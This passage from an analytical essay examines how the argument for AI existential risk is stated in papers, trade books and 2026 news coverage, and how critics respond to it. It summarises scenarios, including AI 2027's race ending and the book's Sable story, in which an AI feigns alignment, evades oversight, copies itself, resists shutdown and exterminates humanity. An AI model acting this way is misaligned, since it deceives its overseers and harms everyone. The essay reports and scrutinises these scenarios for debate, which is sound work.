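The sentence omits all the argument's premises and contains no probability, date, mechanism or policy, so people who fear an engineered pathogen and people who fear a misaligned superintelligence could both sign it. It is also narrower than most of the papers in that it mentions only extinction and not a permanent loss of control. The signatures are good evidence that many experts took the risk seriously, but they are not evidence that the signatories accepted Bostrom's argument, Carlsmith's, or any other in particular.

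Critics cannot answer a premise that the statement does not contain, but they can dispute the priority it calls for or ask why the signatories' opinion should count for much. Later retellings can also make the statement stronger. Geudens (2026), in *What will actually cause AI to 'kill all humans'*, describes it as calling for a priority "comparable to" pandemics and nuclear war. The original word was "alongside", which puts the risks on the same list without claiming that they are equally large.

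### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. The main claim is conditional. If anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, and with as little understanding as people have today, everyone on Earth will die. The authors do not say when someone will build one. Rutt, in *EP 327*, of his podcast, went through the book's main ideas with Soares, and they fit together roughly as follows:

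1. Developers grow AI systems through training instead of designing each part, so they do not understand what is inside them.
2. Nobody knows how to point such a mind at a chosen goal.
3. Only a narrow range of goals would be good for people, so a system whose goals nobody has managed to choose will almost certainly miss it.
4. A superintelligence with other goals would defeat humanity.
5. Governments should therefore ban the race to build one.

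The book keeps more of the scholarly argument than its title suggests, and its account of where goals come from resembles that of Ngo and colleagues. It differs most in the probability it assigns. Its claim assumes that someone builds the system, so it skips Carlsmith's first two premises, which are that such systems will be possible and that people will want them. His original estimates for the other four multiply to about 10 per cent (0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95), while Yudkowsky and Soares put the equivalent figure close to 100. The comparison is rough because a superintelligence would be far more capable than the least powerful systems Carlsmith has in mind, and he might well give a higher figure for it.

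Yudkowsky and Soares's book makes a stronger claim here than most of the papers do, and their other statements suggest that they believe it and did not exaggerate to sell the book. Yudkowsky had already argued for near-certain extinction in *AGI Ruin* (2022), an essay for specialists. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, the host suggested to Soares that powerful AI systems without good values "might" do things that kill people. Soares agreed with the gist but wanted a stronger statement. If the systems do not care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, he said, "we tend to die as a side effect". A critic can fairly attack Yudkowsky and Soares's certainty, but would be wrong to attribute it to Carlsmith.

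The middle of the book tells the story of Sable, an AI that escapes its makers' control and eventually wipes out humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares offer it as one possible route to that outcome, and argue that the outcome is much easier to predict than the route. Several reviewers, including Marcus, found this part the weakest. An implausible step in the story is a good reason to doubt that route, but it counts against the general claim only if other routes would have similar problems.

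The authors also put a long supplement online, with answers to common questions and further discussion for each chapter. If the book doesn't answer an objection, the supplement may. Reviewers can reasonably judge the book as most buyers will read it, but they need to check the supplement before saying that the authors have no reply.

### *AI 2027* and its dates

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over more and more of its research. In late 2027 the staff find signs that their newest system is misaligned, and a committee has to decide whether to keep going. In the "slowdown" ending, one of two, the company replaces the system with a safer one and humanity survives, although a small group of people ends up with enormous power.

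In the "race" ending, the company presses on. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) introduces its criticism by quoting passages about what happens next. The AI waits until "it looks like alignment was solved". It cures most diseases and ends poverty, while filling the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. In mid-2030 it decides that people are in the way, infects almost everyone with a dozen biological weapons, and triggers the weapons with a chemical spray. Drones kill the few survivors.

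The scenario's ending combines several premises from the papers. The AI-driven research is an intelligence explosion, the good behaviour is deceptive alignment, and the factories are an example of instrumental convergence. Kokotajlo and colleagues add the detail that Ngo and colleagues left out, which lets critics such as Kaveh check whether each event is physically possible. The detail also makes the story less probable, because an AI killing people with a chemical trigger in mid-2030 cannot be more likely than AI killing people somehow, at some time. Pinker reports that Scott Alexander, one of the scenario's co-authors, puts the chance of extinction from AI between one in five and one in three, which means that Alexander thinks humanity will probably survive.

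The title of *AI 2027* has caused more confusion than its ending. The year refers to the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly everything people can, and not to human extinction. The forecasters later explained that 2027 was their modal, or single most likely, year for AGI at the time of publication. Their medians, the years by which they thought AGI had a 50 per cent chance of having arrived, were "somewhat longer".

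A forecast's mode can be years earlier than its median. Suppose someone gives AGI a 5 per cent chance of arriving in 2026, 18 per cent in 2027, 14 in 2028, 11 in 2029 and 9 in 2030, with the rest spread over later years. The mode is 2027, but the chance of AGI by the end of that year is only 23 per cent. The median is 2030, when the running total first passes 50 per cent.

The New York Times ran Douthat's (2025) interview with Kokotajlo, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, under the headline "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination". The headline turned a most likely year for AGI into a forecast of AI domination. Kokotajlo and his co-authors are partly responsible for the misunderstanding, since they put the year in the title of *AI 2027*. In September 2025 Kokotajlo told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez that AGI could arrive by 2029. If it has not arrived by the end of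 2027, that will be evidence against the scenario's timetable, but only weak evidence against forecasts that gave later years most of the probability.

### The coverage of Jacob Coxon

In his sentence of 8 September 2026, Coxon attributed the belief to "the people building AI", wrote "could", and gave the end of the decade as the date. Journalists could leave out any of these details. Within two days, some outlets had made the claim stronger and others had made it weaker.

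TMZ's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Explains Why He Exposed A.I. Fears* (2026) presented the belief as Coxon's own and added the condition that there is no regulation. Forlini quoted Coxon's sentence correctly, but the headline attributed to Coxon himself the claim that AI "could kill us all by 2030". A news story in Fortune (2026) used milder wording, saying that some people working on AI believed it could "threaten human life". A critic of the TMZ version might ask Coxon for his evidence that AI will become so dangerous. The relevant evidence for his original sentence is what his former colleagues believe, and several of them confirmed it in public.

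News coverage also merged the researchers' dates. Hubinger's estimate covered "the next decade", or the period up to about 2036, while his colleague Samuel Marks wrote of "the next few years". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported that all three researchers were warning that AI could destroy humans "this decade". Marks had also written of "human extinction, or similarly bad outcomes". The write-up of Coxon's appearance on The Megyn Kelly Show, *Anthropic Whistleblower Breaks Down the Path to How Artificial Intelligence Could Wipe* (2026), quotes those words in full, but the headline mentions only extinction.

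The clearest distortion followed Coxon's interview with Anderson Cooper on CNN. Coxon said that AI might begin to improve itself without human help in the next year or two. This would start the phase in which, according to Hubinger, "there is a chance that we could all die". "That is coming soon," Coxon added. i24NEWS's *A senior AI researcher who resigned warns* prints this passage under a headline that quotes him as saying "The scenario in which we all die is coming soon". Coxon expected the dangerous phase soon, but the headline applies "soon" to everyone's death. Grabien's *Fmr. Anthropic Researcher*, a clip from what appears to be the same interview, keeps the word "chance" in its headline but applies "in the immediate future" to dying.

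Other broadcasters did better. On PBS News Hour's *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026), the Wall Street Journal reporter Amrith Ramkumar explained that the worry was about future systems that train themselves and learn to reject commands. They "might decide that humans aren't necessary to fulfill their objectives", he said, and he stressed that researchers were not necessarily calling this likely. This fairly summarized the third and fourth steps of the argument for an audience with no background. But the presenter attributed a "roughly 10 percent chance" to Coxon when the figure seems to have been Hubinger's, and Ramkumar quoted Hubinger as saying "we" where he had written "I personally". Open Magazine's *'AI could kill us all'* pointed out that the number was one man's estimate, not the company's.

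Most of the coverage also kept the qualification that today's systems are not the danger. TMZ led with it, and NDTV quoted Hubinger's statement that "the risk from present models is low". A critic who replies that current chatbots cannot kill anyone is therefore answering a claim that neither the researchers nor many of the reports made.

Reporters were less good at explaining why an AI would seek power. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists what a rogue system might do, such as evade oversight, copy itself, resist shutdown and attack infrastructure. It mentions misalignment but gives no reason why a misaligned system would do these things. It also mixes the rogue AI argument with the one about human misuse, by describing a rogue AI that makes biological weapons "for nefarious actors". The article is more careful about outcomes, and warns that some people use "doom" to mean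 extinction while others include a loss of control. It then lists estimates from 10 to 99.99 per cent together, although they may not refer to the same event.

Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026) similarly promised nine experts warning that AI could kill everyone "very soon". One of them, Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, had written that he did not know how likely "literal extinction" was, but that AI could go badly for humanity in a number of ways. Hubinger's ten-year timeframe also doesn't closely match "very soon".

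Some of the drama came from the people giving the warnings. In CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill* (2026), Coxon himself compares the development of AI to *Terminator*. According to Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun*, his main point, that competition between companies could produce an AI that nobody can control, was subtler than his famous sentence. He wrote in his thread that preventing a race might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. But he did not set out his premises there, and Marcus noted that Coxon had not made his argument explicit.

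Coxon also claimed that executives and senior researchers choose their words to "sound sensible" in the press while expressing fear in private. If so, what they say in public is sometimes weaker than what they believe, and a careful interview is no more reliable a guide to their views than an alarming headline.

These examples don't show how often the press distorts the argument, because they are prominent items from a few days of coverage of one man, and the clearest errors attract the most attention. A sound content analysis would sample many outlets and years by a fixed rule. Two or more people would independently code each item for probability, date, mechanism and outcome, compare it with what the original speaker said, and report how often they agreed with each other. Counting alarming headlines would not be enough, because some of them accurately report what an alarmed speaker said.

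### One claim in three wordings

All three kinds of text include the claim that AI systems would seek resources whatever their goal. The table sets Bostrom's wording in *The Superintelligent Will* beside Soares's explanation of his book's argument and a line from Coxon's thread that ran in the news.

| | Paper: Bostrom (2012) | Trade book: Soares, on Clearer Thinking | News item: Coxon, in Fortune |
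|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | Resources are useful for "a wide range" of final goals, so "many" agents are likely to seek them | AI systems that do not care about people use the world's resources for their own ends, and "we tend to die as a side effect" | Superhuman systems will soon be able to "acquire real power and resources" |
| Probability | Likely, for many agents | Stronger: death is the usual result | Changed: certain that systems will have the ability, nothing on whether they will use it |
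| Date | None | None | Added: "soon" |
| Mechanism | Resources are a means to almost any goal | Mostly kept: the systems have ends of their own and are indifferent to people | Dropped |

Bostrom's paper described the deadly consequence before Soares did. It includes an AI whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi, and Bostrom argues that this AI would turn on humanity if it expected to calculate more digits that way. But he ties this to particular situations, while Soares presents death as what usually happens.

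The news item changes the claim more. Bostrom gives a reason why a system would want resources, but in the quotation Coxon says only that it could get them. Someone who reads only the quotation can reasonably ask why a machine would try to, which is the question instrumental convergence is meant to answer. A popular account can include the reason briefly, as a guest on Clearer Thinking did: "whatever the goal is, it's useful to have resources".

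## What the reference lists of critics show

Critics usually name, quote or link to the version of the argument they are attacking. Counting these references across many critiques would show roughly which versions critics address, but no one appears to have published such a count for AI existential risk.

In a related study, *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025) examined 3,437 documents to find out how large the field is, which topics it covers and which other fields it interacts with. Their questions concern the people who study catastrophe rather than their critics.

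*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) examines how papers on AI safety and papers on AI ethics, a field concerned with present harms such as biased software, refer to each other. It sorts them by mode of engagement, using categories that *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) credits to Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh. It classes 95.4 per cent of all papers as "disengagement", and three-quarters of the ethics papers never refer to AI safety. Among the ethics papers that do, 5.5 per cent confront the other field directly, compared with 0.9 per cent of the safety papers that refer to ethics. However, these figures count references to a field rather than to particular works, and AI safety covers far more than the argument for existential risk.

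### Thirteen critiques

There is no proper study of this, but a hand count of thirteen critiques gives a first impression. The table lists the source each critic gives when introducing the claim they attack, and leaves out works cited for other purposes. A "remark" is a post, interview or other statement that asserts the danger without giving premises. It still counts as a remark if the critic links to a news report of it.

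Most of the press pieces go back to two remarks from September 2026, Coxon's thread and Hubinger's reply. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) quotes Hubinger as saying "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Bode's *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control* (2026) links a newspaper report and Coxon's post. Jones's *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (2026) links a BBC report for each man, and Hiltzik's *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) quotes Coxon's sentence about the end of the decade. Newport's *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* answers several Anthropic employees who had posted online the day before. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) targets "AI insiders" as a group. Even LaBossiere, a philosopher, works from news reports in *Will AI Kill Us All?* (2026). Lennard's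 *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (2026) also links news reports, but adds the Statement on AI Risk and prints its one sentence in full.

Some academic and policy writers cite earlier work. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) attacks *AI 2027* and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and traces both to Good's 1965 paper and Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. AlgorithmWatch's *AGI and longtermist abstractions* presents the pessimists' view by quoting an analysis by the philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse.

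| Critique | Kind of text | Source given for the argument attacked | Year of source | Version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus | Newsletter | Coxon's CNN interview and thread | 2026 | Remark |
| Bode | Blog | Coxon's post and a news report on it | 2026 | Remark |
| Jones | Newsletter | News reports on Coxon and Hubinger | 2026 | Remark |
| Hiltzik | Newspaper column | Coxon's post | 2026 | Remark |
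| Newport | Blog | Posts by Anthropic employees | 2026 | Remark |
| Jacobin | Magazine | Warnings by AI insiders | 2026 | Remark |
| LaBossiere | Philosopher's blog | News reports on Coxon and AI executives | 2026 | Remark |
| Lennard | News site column | Statement on AI Risk; news reports of remarks | 2023, 2026 | Popular, with remarks |
| Kaveh | Essay | *AI 2027* | 2025 | Popular |
| Pinker | Essay | *AI 2027* | 2025 | Popular |
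| El Louadi | Academic paper | *AI 2027*; Yudkowsky and Soares; Good; Bostrom | 2025, 1965, 2014 | Popular and scholarly |
| AlgorithmWatch | Policy analysis | MacAskill and Moorhouse | 2025 | Scholarly |
| Gallow | Philosophy draft | Bostrom | 2014 | Scholarly |

Seven of the thirteen texts answer only remarks, three answer a popular version of the argument, and three name a scholarly work. These counts describe only these texts, not critics in general. Eight of the texts appeared within eight weeks of Coxon's post, including all seven that answer only remarks. A columnist writing about this week's news will naturally link to it. A table drawn from philosophy journals would probably have leaned toward scholarly works instead.

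Which source a critic answers still matters. Jones's complaint that Coxon's thread gave little detail about how AI would wipe out humanity is fair, but the same complaint about Carlsmith or Kulveit and colleagues would not be.

### How those who warn cite their critics

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has written two surveys of scepticism about AI risk, the second with a co-author. Both try to rebut the sceptics, so their bibliographies show which critics one prominent pessimist has chosen to answer.

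*AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) lists 140 works. By a hand count, about 36 are sceptical, and about 19 of those are magazine articles, blog posts, talks or think-tank notes, including a TED talk by the software engineer Grady Booch and articles in Time and Wired. The other 17 or so are more academic, such as a paper by Selmer Bringsjord in the Journal of Consciousness Studies and Jiří Wiedermann's *A Computability Argument Against Superintelligence*, both from 2012. Some of these are short, including two comments of three pages each in Communications of the ACM, a magazine for computer scientists. Even so, there was more academic criticism by 2021 than one might expect from Swoboda and colleagues, who find "hardly any" scholarly publications that develop the opposing position rigorously.

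Only 11 of the 139 entries in the second survey, *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023), are journal articles, and several of those are not sceptical, including Turing's 1950 paper and two by the risk researcher Seth Baum. Most of the rest are press articles, blog posts, interviews and talks. Some of these defend the warnings, such as the mathematician Olle Häggström's blog posts against individual sceptics, so fewer than 128 of the entries are popular critiques.

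The second bibliography omits Bringsjord and Wiedermann, whom Yampolskiy had cited two years earlier, so it partly reflects what its authors chose to include and is not enough to show that criticism of AI risk mostly takes place outside journals. Although its subtitle is "A Comprehensive Survey", it also omits Müller and Cannon's paper and Katja Grace's counterarguments, both from 2022. The authors may already have stopped collecting by then, since the latest dated entries are from 2021.

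Those who defend the warnings also rely on informal remarks. Yampolskiy quotes a Facebook post in which LeCun argues that nobody has reason to build a drive for control into a machine, and answers it by citing Omohundro's paper. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, cites a post on X for LeCun's estimate that the chance of doom is below 1 per cent, and another post for Yampolskiy's estimate. Swoboda and colleagues take the views of Timnit Gebru, a prominent critic of the focus on existential risk, from a news report of what she said at a conference. An opponent who answers an argument made on Facebook has to cite Facebook, and the columnists who answered Coxon can offer the same excuse, since he had made his case in a thread and in interviews.

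A paper can also cite a critic without engaging with the criticism. Yampolskiy engages with LeCun's criticism, but mostly not with *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*, a 2016 talk by the web developer Maciej Cegłowski. He lists several of the talk's arguments by name, such as "Einstein's Cat" and "Emus", calls them "so weak they are not worth describing", and refers the reader to other people's replies.

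In the same survey Yampolskiy accuses many critics of not knowing the literature, or of having met only its weaker arguments, but he does not count how many. A possible explanation, which Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy cite from the writer Philip Trammell, is that people who find the introductory argument unconvincing stop there and never see the deeper ones. Suppose that 1,000 people read a newspaper account, 200 find it plausible enough to read a book, and 100 of those go on to the papers. Nearly everyone who has read the papers will then believe the argument, and they will notice that the sceptics they meet have not read much. This would happen whether the papers were right or wrong, because the other 900 dropped out before reaching them.

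### Who writes with whom

Co-authorship is another measure of the distance between research communities. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They kept papers that matched at least one term on their lists of 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then used a language model to discard irrelevant ones, which left 6,442. They labelled a paper pure safety or pure ethics if all its matches came from one list, and mixed otherwise. They labelled authors the same way, by combining the scores of their papers.

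Their main result is that 83.1 per cent of co-authorship ties join people in the same camp. Their network includes only people with at least two of the papers, and 51 per cent of them count as mixed. If mixed authors have an average number of co-authors, at least half of all ties must involve one of them, so 83.1 per cent cannot be the share of all ties that join two pure specialists. Presumably they either left out the ties of mixed authors or treated mixed authors as a separate camp, and the choice would affect the result.

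The abstract also reports that 5 per cent of papers carry more than 85 per cent of the connections between the two communities. The detailed results give a similar figure for authors, with the best-connected 5 per cent lying on 88.1 per cent of the shortest chains of co-authors linking safety to ethics. But when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4 per cent. So nearly all of this concentration comes from a few people writing with many others, which would be true of the network even without a division between the camps.

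The evidence on distance is also mixed. Within five co-authorship steps, 16.9 per cent of safety–ethics pairs are connected, compared with the 21.5 per cent expected if the labels were random. But only 15.0 per cent of pairs within ethics are connected at that distance, so ethics researchers are slightly more likely to be connected to safety researchers than to each other. At seven steps, the gap between the communities is no longer statistically significant.

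These camps are not the two sides of the dispute over extinction. The safety terms include "prompt injection" and "interpretability" as well as "existential risk", so a safety researcher in this network may have no view on whether AI will kill everyone, and neither may an ethics researcher who studies biased hiring software. Roytburg and Miller chose co-authorship over citations partly because they regard citations as a noisy signal, and they acknowledge that their network does not measure intellectual influence. Opponents can read each other's work closely without writing papers together.

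### What a citation cannot show

Citations can suggest that a critic engaged with a work more closely than they did. Authors sometimes copy references from other papers without reading the works, and a reference list does not show which works the author is arguing against. For example, the list in *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats* (2025) includes both the physicist Max Tegmark's trade book *Life 3.0* and an academic book by Yampolskiy, but a reader has to check the text to find out whether the paper argues against either.

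A critic can also cite the right works but misdescribe them. El Louadi names more versions of the argument than anyone else in the table, and correctly identifies the earlier academic work behind them. But he writes that *AI 2027* and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* both assert that superintelligent AI will "almost certainly" destroy humanity or make it obsolete within a decade. The book gives no date for superintelligence, and humanity survives in one of the two endings of *AI 2027*.

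Conversely, critics may know works they do not cite. The table lists Marcus as answering a remark, but he has also reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book. LaBossiere links only to news reports when he introduces the warnings, but he has been debating whether AI will kill everyone since the 1980s, long before most of the works in the table were written.

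## What critics in the press and popular books argue against

Critics who write for the public often object to the attention a predicted AI catastrophe gets, the people who talk about it or the date they give, rather than address the reasons for expecting one. Swoboda and colleagues reconstructed the three arguments they believed were the most popular in the media.

Swoboda and colleagues are roughly right that academics develop the warnings while most of the criticism appears in the media, but there are exceptions besides the papers in Yampolskiy's survey. The University of Washington press release *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today* describes an academic paper that makes one of the three arguments. The philosopher David Thorstad, whose blog post Swoboda and colleagues use as a source, also writes technical criticism.

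There are two reasons for caution about their verdicts. They don't attribute the reconstructions to any particular critic, so a weak premise may be their own. One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on this risk. His job is no reason to dismiss the paper, since anyone can check the premises.

### Distraction, human frailty and checkpoints

The distraction argument has two premises:

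1. Talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, turns public discussion towards future risks, and leads politicians to concentrate their bills on future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI is doing now.

Neither premise contradicts any of the five steps to catastrophe, so a person could accept both this argument and Carlsmith's. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT's success explains both the increase and the worry. They also note that Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risks. They conclude that the argument is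 largely unsupported, though they allow that some distraction may occur.

Their examples refute the claim that politicians deal only with future risks. But a few examples cannot show whether politicians would have done more about present harms if nobody had mentioned extinction. The reconstruction also omits the common complaint that executives ask for regulation that would protect their own companies.

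The second argument starts from human frailty, which includes ignorance, carelessness, selfishness and poor regulation:

1. AI can pose an existential risk only if human frailty contributes to it.
2. If so, people can reduce the risk by correcting the relevant frailties.
3. They have other good reasons to correct them.
4. If they can reduce the risk by doing what they should do anyway, scenarios of superintelligence and takeover need few resources of their own.

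This argument mainly concerns the second step, because more careful developers might avoid building systems with the wrong aims. It is consistent with the claim that careless developers would build them. Swoboda and colleagues accept that correcting human failings would prevent many serious harms, but they doubt the first and last premises. Several research teams might each act responsibly and still create a danger when someone combines their results. A defender could call the combination careless, but if every harm from technology counts as a result of human frailty, the first premise is trivial. And people may have to study takeover scenarios to find out which failings matter most.

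Swoboda and colleagues add that humanity may have only one chance to respond correctly to superintelligence. This reply fits Bostrom's sudden jump better than Carlsmith's account, in which weaker systems may give warning. They also cite Boudreaux, of the research organisation RAND, for the view that severe risk could come from a slow-moving disaster as existing problems get worse. That view resembles Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, so it is closer to another version of existential risk than to a denial of it.

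The checkpoints argument comes closest to denying the steps themselves:

1. A superintelligence could threaten humanity only after people had passed several checkpoints.
2. These include building it, giving up control of the resources it needs, automating the whole economy, giving it access to weapons of mass destruction, and failing to shut it down.
3. At each checkpoint people can intervene.

Some critics argue that people can prevent the catastrophe. They accept, at least for the sake of argument, that a superintelligence could exist and have goals that conflict with human values. Some, such as Pinker, question the first step by saying that people need not build one. Others deny the fourth step. Blake Richards and colleagues argued in 2023 that a superintelligence would preserve people because it would depend on them for energy and computer chips. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, a former head of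 Google, asked whether people wouldn't notice the danger and turn the computers off. By 2023 he was calling AI an existential risk himself, mainly because of misuse.

Swoboda and colleagues think it would be too late to intervene once a superintelligence existed, because it could earn money on financial markets, manipulate people, break into military networks and copy itself elsewhere. Much of this follows from defining superintelligence as far better than people at almost everything, so the argument is a weaker reply to a critic who asks how Carlsmith's less capable systems would escape.

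They find the earliest checkpoint more promising, but doubt that people would recognise a dangerous system in time or agree not to build it. They note that no leading lab joined the pause that the Future of Life Institute called for in 2023. Lennard reports that by September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX were urging a slowdown. That made an agreement look more likely than it had in 2023, though keeping to a slowdown would be harder than urging one.

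Even if all its premises are true, the checkpoints argument shows only that people *can* prevent a catastrophe. Carlsmith agrees that they can, and he estimates how likely they are to fail.

### What five critics deny

In 2023 the journal Nature published an editorial titled *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. It contrasts "fearmongering narratives" about existential risks with "serious discussion about actual risks", which implies that extinction is not an actual risk. But the reasons that Swoboda and colleagues report from it concern the effects of talking about existential risks. The editors compare such talk to a magician's sleight of hand and say it feeds an arms race between nations, encourages investment and lets a few executives and technologists dominate the debate.

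The philosopher Huw Price replies that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) uses commercial aviation as a rough standard. There are about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, so the risk is around one in 10 million per flight. Price offers this figure as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the species. Carlsmith's original estimate is half a million times higher. Anyone who sets the danger aside therefore needs a reason to think it extremely unlikely, and calling it speculative is not enough. Price's principle does not settle how much to spend on reducing the danger, and he thinks governments should deal with present harms too.

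Marcus is more specific about what he rejects. In his September 2026 article, he says he does not believe that machines are trying to take over, now or soon, though he grants that AI poses real risks and that superintelligence will presumably exist one day. He also complains that pessimists imagine a war between humans and machines without knowing anything about how wars work. He is not convinced by Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which he considers the best attempt he has seen to explain how everyone would die. He still defends Coxon against attacks on his character, and says there is good reason to think that people at some AI companies mean what they say.

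This is a real objection to the fourth and fifth steps in versions that end in a violent takeover, but it does not apply to Kulveit and colleagues' account, in which people lose control without a war. Marcus has also taken the risk seriously for some time. According to CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* (2023), he signed the letter asking for a pause in 2023 but did not sign the Statement on AI Risk. In *If Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die?*, his post about Yudkowsky and Soares's book, he advised readers, "Don't panic. Don't dismiss."

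Lennard, writing in The Intercept the same month, argues that it does not matter whether the executives believe their warnings or want more investment. She calls talk of existential risk "a highly convenient way" to avoid dealing with known harms. She finds the timing suspicious because the warnings came as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing.

The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna deny more than that. In the opening chapter of their 2025 book, *The AI Con*, they mainly criticize "p(doom)", shorthand for a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. They describe a meeting in late 2023 at which Senator Chuck Schumer asked the guests for their p(doom) and the answers ranged from 0 to 90 per cent. They regard these numbers as fantasy, and contrast them with the cases of Robert Williams and Porcha Woodruff, whom Detroit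 police arrested after facial recognition software misidentified them. Such a wide range is a fair reason to distrust any single estimate, but not to assume that the true figure is close to zero.

Bender and Hanna also reject the first step, since they regard "artificial intelligence" as a marketing term for several unrelated kinds of automation. *"The AI Con" Con*, a hostile review, objects that their picture of what AI can do would have been accurate in 2020. The book went to press in late 2024, according to the magazine Eye, and progress since then has made this part of their case much weaker, though the wrongful arrests are no less serious.

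In *More Everything Forever* (2025), the science journalist Adam Becker argues more broadly against the visions of the future that technology billionaires promote, including space settlement, an AI paradise and AI doom. He calls claims of existential risk from superintelligent AI unfounded, according to the podcast Keen On America. He also rejects the prediction by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that AGI would arrive within four years, and thinks the billionaires should face problems such as climate change. In an interview with Hendrix (2025), *Adam Becker Takes Aim at Silicon Valley Nonsense*, he calls them "true believers" who have persuaded themselves that what is good for them is good for humanity.

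| Critic | The risk | The date | The priority | The speakers' sincerity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nature editorial | Implies that it is not an "actual" risk | No specific date disputed | Disputes | Questions |
| Marcus | Accepts serious risks, doubts extinction | Denies extinction by 2030 | Disputes | Accepts for at least some companies |
| Lennard | Case does not depend on it | Case does not depend on it | Disputes | Sets aside |
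| Bender and Hanna | Deny | No separate argument | Dispute | Call the talk a "ruse", but grant that some sellers seem to believe it |
| Becker | Denies | Denies AGI within four years | Disputes | Accepts |

Other critics in the press also deny a step in the argument outright. Newport, for example, says that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot create superintelligent AI. But the priority is the only thing all five critics in the table dispute.

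### Whether extinction news lowers concern about present harms

If talk of extinction distracts the public, people who read about it should worry less about present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants saw five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential dangers, its present harms or its benefits, except for a control group, which saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style would not affect the results.

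On a five-point scale, the existential headlines raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause such disasters by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The rating for present harms also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, although the increase in the third was not significant after correcting for the number of tests.

One result did suggest distraction. In the second experiment, the existential headlines lowered the rated impact of present harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, just short of significance after correction (adjusted *P* = 0.051). In the larger third experiment, the estimated effect was a rise of 0.11 points, too small to distinguish from no change. In every group, people thought AI more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

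These experiments are good evidence against the simplest form of the distraction argument. But participants could rate both dangers highly, whereas newspapers have limited front-page space and parliaments have limited time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments don't show how warnings affect funding, regulation or which issues institutions take up. Nature's editors and Lennard complain mostly about these institutional effects. To test for them, researchers would need to track budgets, bills and news coverage before and after a wave of warnings.

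### The charge of a corporate plot

Some critics argue that AI companies gain from frightening people. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, distinguishes three versions of this charge. The first is that warning that AI could kill everyone helps sell it by making it sound powerful. Jacobin takes this view, and reads warnings from AI insiders as a claim that their work is supremely important and needs unprecedented investment. The second is that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. The third is regulatory capture, in which companies use public fear to obtain rules that favour them. Common Dreams' *Don't Fear AI—Fear the CEOs Behind the Curtain* (2026) makes this charge.

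Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, calls all three versions clearly false. He first points to people outside the companies. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, over half put the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power at 10 per cent or more. Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about the danger, and Kokotajlo risked $2 million in shares when he left OpenAI. By contrast, LeCun, who is not worried, runs an AI company worth $3 billion.

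Alexander's second point is that some executives were worried before they had anything to sell. Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic, discussed the danger of superintelligence with Yudkowsky and others in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed.

He overstates one detail when he writes that neither Hinton nor Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company, since Hinton had spent about ten years at Google. But someone who quits a job to warn people about his employer's technology is unlikely to be trying to sell it. Together these cases are strong evidence that the companies did not invent the warning to sell products. They also count against the claim in Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the industry imposed the story, as does the fact that Turing and Wiener raised the worry decades before these companies existed.

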